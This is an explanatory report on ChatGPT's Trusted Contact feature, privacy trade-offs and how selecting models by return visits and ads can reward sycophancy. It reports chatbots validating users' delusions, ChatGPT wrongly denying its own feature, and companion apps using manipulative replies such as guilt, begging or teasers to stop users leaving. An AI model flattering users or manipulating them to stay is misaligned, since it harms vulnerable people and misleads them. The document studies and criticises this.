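In September 2026, NPR, the US public broadcaster, checked whether ChatGPT tells people that Trusted Contact exists. Megan Lim, a producer who had never used the chatbot, installed the app and created an account. The app asked her to choose a voice but didn't mention the feature. When she asked about it, ChatGPT answered that it didn't see a feature by that name and suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after her colleague Rhitu Chatterjee insisted that it was a ChatGPT feature.

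Chatterjee already used ChatGPT, but she and her editor had never received a notice about Trusted Contact, and neither had several other users they asked. This sample is too small to show how many people OpenAI has told. But OpenAI didn't mention the feature when Lim signed up, though it easily could have.

Gaby Raila, an OpenAI spokesperson, told NPR that Trusted Contact didn't work in ChatGPT's voice mode and that the company was working on it. She described "good adoption" but gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the invented 5% figure is too high or too low.

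Raila also said that ChatGPT may suggest the feature when someone writes about suicidal thoughts and seems to be in significant emotional distress. The suggestion may come too late to help that night, because the user has to find the settings, choose someone and send an invitation. ChatGPT can't alert the contact until that person accepts, and a friend may be asleep when the invitation arrives.

Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer Trusted Contact to all users before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside tried the setup and found it simple, but thought it might be harder to follow for someone who was very upset.

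Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. This gives them a reason not to name a contact. A trained clinician can work through that reluctance and help them choose someone, but Lockman doubted that a chatbot could.

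The experts also had reasons for hope. Whiteside runs a non-profit with peer support groups for people who have had suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. In focus groups earlier in 2026, participants told her team they would like to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. They described someone they could reach out to themselves, which fits the prompt in step 4 better than the automatic alert. They already knew how much other people can help in a crisis, so they may be more willing to enrol than someone who has never told anyone about such thoughts.

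Lockman thinks anything that connects people could help in theory, since a sense of belonging protects against suicide. But the research on belonging is about having relationships, and it doesn't show that a message from a company to a friend will strengthen one. Lockman wants to see research on the feature itself before she believes it saves lives.

OpenAI could do that research without withholding alerts from anyone in danger. It could invite a random half of its adult users to enrol now and the other half six months later, then compare how many in each group enrol and how many later get help. Suicide is rare enough that even a large trial might not detect a difference in deaths, but the trial could show whether an invitation at sign-up works better than one during a crisis.

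### The therapist network

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was considering how to build a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT. It wanted to connect people with a therapist before a crisis became acute, but warned that this would take time.

Behavioral Health Business' *What ChatGPT's Health Focus Means for Behavioral Health* (2026) reported that the tool still hadn't appeared in January 2026. In its February update on its mental health work, OpenAI promised Trusted Contact but did not mention therapists. OpenAI has a Global Physicians Network of more than 260 doctors, but they advise the company rather than serve users.

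The delay is understandable. A company that refers a suicidal user to a therapist has to check that the therapist is licensed where the user lives, has an appointment available and charges a fee the user can afford. It also has to decide what ChatGPT should do while the user waits.

Behavioral Health Business sees value in such a network for patients and for therapists who need clients. Helplines offer immediate support, and a friend can notice that something is wrong, but neither can assess whether a person is manic and arrange treatment, as a clinician in the network could.

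### Privacy, false alarms and the police

A user can't take back what an alert reveals. If he wrote about suicide only because a novel upset him, his contact may still worry about him for months. OpenAI's human reviewers should prevent many of these mistakes, but this requires letting strangers at the company read very private conversations. Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare, so the reviewers may read many chats by people who were never in danger.

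False alarms could also make later alerts less effective. A contact who has checked in twice and found nothing wrong may respond more slowly the third time. To limit this damage, the sample alert includes a warning that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation. The warning is honest, but it also gives a reluctant contact a reason to wait.

The contact may be the wrong person by the time the alert arrives. Someone who named his partner in May might have gone through a bitter separation by October. Users can change their contact, but a person in crisis is unlikely to think of it. Asking users every few months to confirm their choice would be an easy precaution.

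In August 2025, OpenAI said that, to respect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But staff could refer a case if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else. Sam Altman later suggested that calling the authorities might be reasonable when a young person was seriously discussing suicide and the company couldn't reach the parents. The company had not yet released a written policy on this, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

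With Trusted Contact, the friend may have to decide whether to call emergency services. The friend may know where the user lives and whether the user often talks this way. But the friend hasn't read the conversation, and the reviewer who may have read it sends only a general warning. It would help the friend decide if the warning also included whether the danger seemed immediate, which wouldn't require quoting the user.

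There are good reasons not to send the police whenever a classifier flags a message. An officer can save someone in immediate danger, but can also terrify a person who believes the authorities are watching him. If users expected a police visit, many would probably stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot.

Anthropic's protocol directs the user to helplines and doesn't provide for alerts to relatives or the police. A trained helpline responder who fears an immediate and serious risk may involve others, usually after trying to work with the caller first. The protocol also refers to internal procedures for outside concerns, such as a report from a worried friend. Anthropic separately processes emergency police requests for data, but this helps only if the police already know that someone is in danger.

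### What if the user isn't suicidal?

These systems leave out people like the sleepless driver who thinks he is invincible. In August 2025, OpenAI planned for ChatGPT to explain to him that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest, but it didn't propose alerting anyone else. He wouldn't set off Trusted Contact because he isn't suicidal. He could easily kill someone on the road, but OpenAI's review of threats to others is for users who are planning harm, and he isn't.

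Anthropic also deals with delusions mainly through Claude's replies. In simulated conversations, its 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. They did less well when continuing real conversations in which an older Claude model might have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in 10% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

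Some of the conversations may have had little to correct, because Anthropic hadn't selected them for bad replies, so the results aren't failure rates of 63 to 90%. But the company accepted that the models had significant room for improvement. It attributed Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushback, which could feel excessive to users, and said it had reduced this tendency in Opus. If a model goes along with a delusion carried over from earlier replies, the crisis banner may never appear, and the user may depend on someone outside the chat to question the delusion.

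OpenAI could let users opt in to alerts for other warning signs. A woman with bipolar disorder might ask ChatGPT, while she is well, to alert her sister if she later writes that she hasn't slept for three nights and plans to spend her savings. The alert could report just those facts, so OpenAI wouldn't have to diagnose anything. Such alerts would probably include more false alarms than alerts about suicide, unless each user chose specific signs.

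She might also remove her sister as a contact as soon as she became manic and felt wonderful. Delaying removals by three days would prevent that, but it would also keep an abusive contact in place for those three days. She could choose the delay herself when she enrols. However, if someone fears that his family is conspiring with the chatbot, any alert could seem to prove it. A person in a first episode of psychosis wouldn't know he had a reason to enrol.

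Allan Brooks's brother already suspected mania, so alerting him might have added little. Brooks wanted someone to tell him whether the mathematics was real, and a mathematician might have been the most useful person to contact for a delusion like his.

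## Did any safeguard change the incentive to keep users coming back?

A company that retrains its chatbot, bars teenagers or alerts a user's friend still gains when people come back. After the failures of 2025, OpenAI added safety tests to its launch process. But it never announced that it had stopped measuring success by return visits, and in October 2025 it reportedly set a target for more daily users. Character.AI gave up more than OpenAI did when it closed its main product to minors.

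It is less certain that this incentive caused validation failures. The best evidence is what OpenAI employees said about a single launch.

### Time, return visits and subscriptions

"Engagement" can mean time per session, return visits or paid subscriptions, and these don't always rise together. A woman who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every evening returns daily but stays two minutes. A man who spends a whole Sunday arguing with it about physics may never come back. Some subscribers pay every month but rarely open the app.

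In its August 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. These aims are compatible, since a company can want frequent visits without wanting long ones. But people can also keep returning to something that isn't useful. Allan Brooks came back for three weeks to work on a worthless theory, and by this measure each day he returned counted as evidence that ChatGPT was useful.

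### How counting return visits could favour validation

A company could end up with a model that validates users even if nobody wanted one. Suppose its engineers build several versions, compare them in an A/B test on small groups of users, and release the one that brings the most people back. If agreeable replies make people return, the released version will usually be a little more agreeable than the average candidate.

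The effect can build up over several releases. In a simple statistical model, the average rise in agreeableness per release is

$$\text{rise} = \rho \, m_n \, \sigma$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of agreeableness among the candidates, and ρ is the correlation between a candidate's agreeableness and its return rate. *m*ₙ is how far the best of *n* candidates usually exceeds the average, in standard deviations, which is about 1.16 for five candidates. If ρ is only 0.3, a value invented for illustration, each release is about 0.35 standard deviations more agreeable than the last. After six releases, the model is as agreeable as the top 2% of the versions the engineers might have built at the start.

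This calculation assumes that each batch of candidates starts from the last winner and varies as much as the one before, and that no other test selects against agreement. It illustrates how a weak preference for agreement can matter if a company repeatedly selects for it without measuring it.

Approval reward scores single replies during training, while return visits help OpenAI choose between finished models. The blogger ziyunli, in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, quotes a Wall Street Journal article on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, a method staff called "local user preference optimization".

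Removing one of these pressures therefore leaves the other. If OpenAI took every thumbs-up and preference vote out of training, its candidate models would still differ in warmth because of their example replies or personality settings, and the warmest could still win the A/B test. If OpenAI ignored return visits instead, training would still reward each candidate for agreeing with users. The two pressures can also favour different replies. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that settles her question and never need to ask again, while a hint about tomorrow's "breakthrough" might annoy her and still bring her back.

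### The launch of "HH"

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a launch that followed much the same steps. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial at the time because researchers were used to judging their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

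For that month's update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH went too far in keeping conversations going and validating the user, but OpenAI released it anyway and withdrew it days later.

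OpenAI's post-mortem supports part of this account. OpenAI listed "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests examine, but didn't say how much weight they carried. HH also differed from earlier versions in its memory and training data, so people may have come back partly because it remembered more or answered better. The employees' account shows that return visits counted in favour of a sycophantic model, but not that sycophancy caused the visits. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues make that link plausible, but the researchers only asked people whether they would return and didn't track whether they did.

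OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to GG, a version from late March that already had the problem. Sam Altman soon conceded that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve gains in maths, science and coding that it would have lost by going back further, rather than to retain users. This shows how a company can knowingly keep an agreeable model for its other merits.

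### Growth targets before and after the safeguards

OpenAI had been planning for more frequent use well before HH. Its strategy paper for the first half of 2025 became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google, and the exhibit list in US Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC [2020]* (2025) dates it to 2 December 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions*, OpenAI planned two "moats" to raise daily usage, but the methods are blacked out in the paper. OpenAI wanted enough use by mid-2025 to try out new sources of revenue.

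The paper also lists "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's long-run competitors. Those interactions include asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, so the company isn't necessarily trying to isolate anyone. The phrase still sounds sinister beside the case of a teenager who confided in ChatGPT instead of his family. The Decoder's account mentions no plan to make replies more validating.

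A later target is more troubling because it came just after a safety improvement. In October 2025, the month of the clinicians' retraining, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees cited by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

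The pressure to keep users coming back continued. In December, Altman raised the alert level to "code red" and asked for faster, more reliable and better personalised answers, Quartz reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still struggling with subscribers who cancelled.

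A faster chatbot that answers more questions can raise daily use without harming anyone. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November as a more conversational model, did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's test of emotional reliance. No public evidence ties the worse result to the 5% goal, although the timing fits a push to reconnect with users.

OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". Spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds the product to help people thrive and reach their goals, and repeated that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. This would be more convincing if OpenAI explained how it tells healthy visits from unhealthy ones when it compares two models.

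OpenAI had reason to know the risk of training chatbots to keep people coming back. In 2020, its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Some said on online forums that they needed their companion to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, warned about the risk. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

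### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Companion apps provide more direct evidence of chatbots discouraging users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used GPT-4o to simulate users of six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o made small talk for four exchanges, then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative.

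| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye | Carried ads |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) and sold no premium extras at the time. Its result fits the idea that the business model matters, but Flourish is only one app and also differs from the others in purpose and design. Advertising doesn't explain the ranking among the commercial apps, because Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate.

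The audit can't show that a company deliberately made its characters clingy. A character might beg a user to stay because its model was trained on romantic fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also chose from popular characters, and characters may become popular because they keep users from leaving, which could happen without the company intending it.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied the chatbot's reply. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

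| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 70 |

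All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, and the hint worked best. People who saw the hint were more curious but didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more. In a third experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

Begging and grabbing kept people for longer but made them more inclined to quit the app, so a company that selected for return visits might get rid of both. The hint did not make people more inclined to quit, so a company that watched only cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

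These experiments measured about a minute of extra chat among paid recruits, and stated intentions rather than actual return visits. They also didn't test validation failures. An app can keep a user chatting without agreeing that his neighbours are spying on him. But if a man who believes this tries to close the app and gets another tempting message, he stays exposed to whatever the chatbot says next.

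### Which safeguards touched the incentive?

A safeguard could change the incentive by altering what a model must do to be released, what growth managers aim for, or how the company earns money. The 2025 safeguards mostly did none of these:

| Safeguard | Launch criteria | Growth targets | Source of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April rollback | Sycophancy tests and a promise to heed testers' doubts | No announced change | No change |
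| Break reminders, routing, parental controls | No announced change | No announced change | No change |
| Retraining with clinicians | New tests for psychosis and emotional reliance | Reported goal of 5% more daily users that month | No change |
| Character.AI's ban for minors | No announced change | No announced change | Gave up open-ended chat with minors |

The new launch tests limit which models OpenAI can choose on the basis of return visits. But as employees described the process, OpenAI first removed candidates with poor test scores and then compared the rest by trying them on users. If the first step included a sycophancy test, the company would still choose the passing candidate that appealed to users most. Models could then become as agreeable as the test allows, and agreeable in any way it doesn't detect.

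In an August 2025 post, OpenAI also wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It didn't say that those measures would replace return visits in launch decisions, which would have changed the incentive considerably.

The MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT and loneliness with OpenAI found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises much better than the earlier model, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported. But GPT-5 still faltered when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. Such people tend to come back, so counting return visits would not distinguish them from satisfied users, though reading their messages could.

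### Is a subscription business different?

OpenAI withdrew HH even though the model did well on return visits, which counts against the charge that the company puts retention first. It was responding to public ridicule as well as to a safety problem, but it accepted a version that was less popular by its own measures. It also made GPT-5 less validating and switched subscribers away from the models they had chosen, which infuriated many of them. If Turley was right that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, the safety changes reduced use somewhat. The improved handling of delusions survived in most later models.

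OpenAI also does not need its most vulnerable users for growth. It estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Even if all of them began visiting daily, the share of users who visit daily would rise by at most 0.15 percentage points. Harm to these users is more likely to be a side effect of a change that slightly pleases everyone else.

OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will want to subscribe for a long time. The economics partly bear this out. If a subscriber pays *p* a month, uses the chatbot for *h* hours at a computing cost of *c* per hour, and has a chance *q* of cancelling each month, the company can expect to earn

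$$\frac{p - c\,h}{q}$$

before other costs. Take an invented subscriber who pays $20, chats for 20 hours at 10 cents an hour and has a 5% chance of cancelling. She is worth $360. If she doubles her hours, her value falls to $320. If she keeps her old hours but her chance of cancelling falls to 4%, it rises to $450.

A company that sells flat-rate subscriptions has a strong reason to prevent cancellations, but no reason to want long sessions for their own sake. If an affectionate chatbot doubled a subscriber's hours and also cut her chance of cancelling to 4%, she would be worth $400, and the company would still make more money from her. The formula gives the same value whether she stays because she trusts the chatbot's advice or because she can't bear to lose it. Relying on trust may be more profitable in the long term, since a scandal can drive away many subscribers at once, but a manager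 with a December target may not wait for that.

### What advertising changed

In its December 2024 strategy paper, OpenAI said that not relying on ads was an advantage because it gave the company "flexibility on what to build". It also warned that "growth and revenue won't line up forever", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT future just revealed*. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with US adults on the free and Go plans.

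By 31 August, ads ran in more than 40 countries and were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That month OpenAI also described advertising as support for "the vast majority" of its users, who may never pay for a subscription. The argument that subscribers stay because of trust therefore always applied to only a minority of users.

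Ads can make longer sessions by free users profitable. In the invented example, each hour of use costs the company 10 cents and earns nothing without ads. If ads bring in 15 cents an hour, the company makes 5 cents on each hour. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an option that reflects this, letting free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

OpenAI has made several promises that limit the risk. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that ads will not influence answers, that OpenAI does "not optimize for time spent", and that it puts trust ahead of revenue. In its ad test, OpenAI kept ads away from conversations about health and mental health, and from accounts whose users it believed to be under 18. The promise about time again leaves out return visits, which also matter to advertisers.

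A conversation about suicide should therefore carry no ads if OpenAI recognises it, but a happy conversation about a new kind of mathematics might carry many, because nothing marks it as a mental health topic. Teenagers whom the age system mistakes for adults can also see ads, which gives OpenAI a financial reason to tolerate those mistakes. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the ad system also uses past chats, which gives the company another reason to keep memory on.

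However, in most campaigns advertisers now pay for clicks or for results such as purchases. A man who spends 14 hours on his theory may click on nothing, so advertisers would rather reach someone who is choosing a sofa. Ads may therefore push ChatGPT to encourage shopping more than long conversations.

Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher who resigned as the ad test began, expected the first ads to follow the rules. In an essay republished by DT Next, she argued that later ones might not, because advertising gives OpenAI strong reasons to override its own principles, as she believes happened at Facebook. Citing press reports, she also wrote that OpenAI was already optimising for daily users, and she inferred that it was probably doing so by making the model more flattering. Her essay therefore adds little evidence about how OpenAI trains its models.

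OpenAI reported in March 2026 that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This suggests that people don't mind the ads. But a deluded user may trust ChatGPT completely, so these measures can't show whether it now validates him more.

### Remedies aimed at the incentive

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has asked companies about this incentive. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). They were Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, and the first question on the FTC's list was how they "monetize user engagement" (FTC, 2025). The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer after receiving it.

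Through such an inquiry, the FTC can obtain documents that outside researchers can't, perhaps including the results of A/B tests. But it conducts the inquiry under a power meant for broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, so the inquiry doesn't by itself require companies to change how they release models. The FTC was also mainly interested in children, and Brooks was an adult of 48.

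State laws have started to restrict particular techniques for bringing users back. California's Adam's Law will require push notifications to be off by default for children, and New York will ban companion chatbots from flattering children. These rules take effect in 2027, so they were not yet enforceable in early December 2026. Neither law stops a company from choosing the model that brings back the most adults.

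Hitzig proposes that businesses which use AI to replace paid work pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else, much as US telecom carriers help fund rural phone lines. This could remove the need for ads, but a company would still want more users than its rivals. She also proposes a board, including independent experts and users' representatives, that would make binding decisions about how the company uses conversations for advertising. The board would also need power over launches to affect validation.

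*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests regular independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who shape the model's behaviour. These measures would help if advertisers' interests began to influence the model's replies. They would not have stopped HH, which OpenAI released before ChatGPT had ads.

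A more direct remedy would be to make companies publish how often users return to each candidate model they compare. The total number of daily users would not be enough, because it can rise for good reasons. Outsiders would also need each model's scores for sycophancy and emotional reliance, and would need to know which model the company chose. If companies repeatedly chose the more sycophantic models, the pattern would be hard to explain away. Companies would object that publishing these figures reveals trade secrets, so a regulator or auditor might have to review them in confidence.

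Companies could also test a new model's effect on people's wellbeing before releasing it to everyone. They already randomly assign users to old and new versions. They would have to keep some of those groups in place for weeks, ask volunteers about sleep, loneliness and time with other people, and count signs of psychosis or mania in both groups.

Detecting a change in a rare harm requires large test groups. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. For an 80% chance of detecting a model that doubled this rate, by the usual statistical standard, a company would need about 34,000 users in each group. Detecting a 10% increase would require more than two million per group. A company with a billion weekly users could easily run the first test. It could also run the second, but that would expose many people to a model that might be harming them.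 Either test would protect users only if the company decided beforehand that a bad result would block the launch, even if the model brought more users back.
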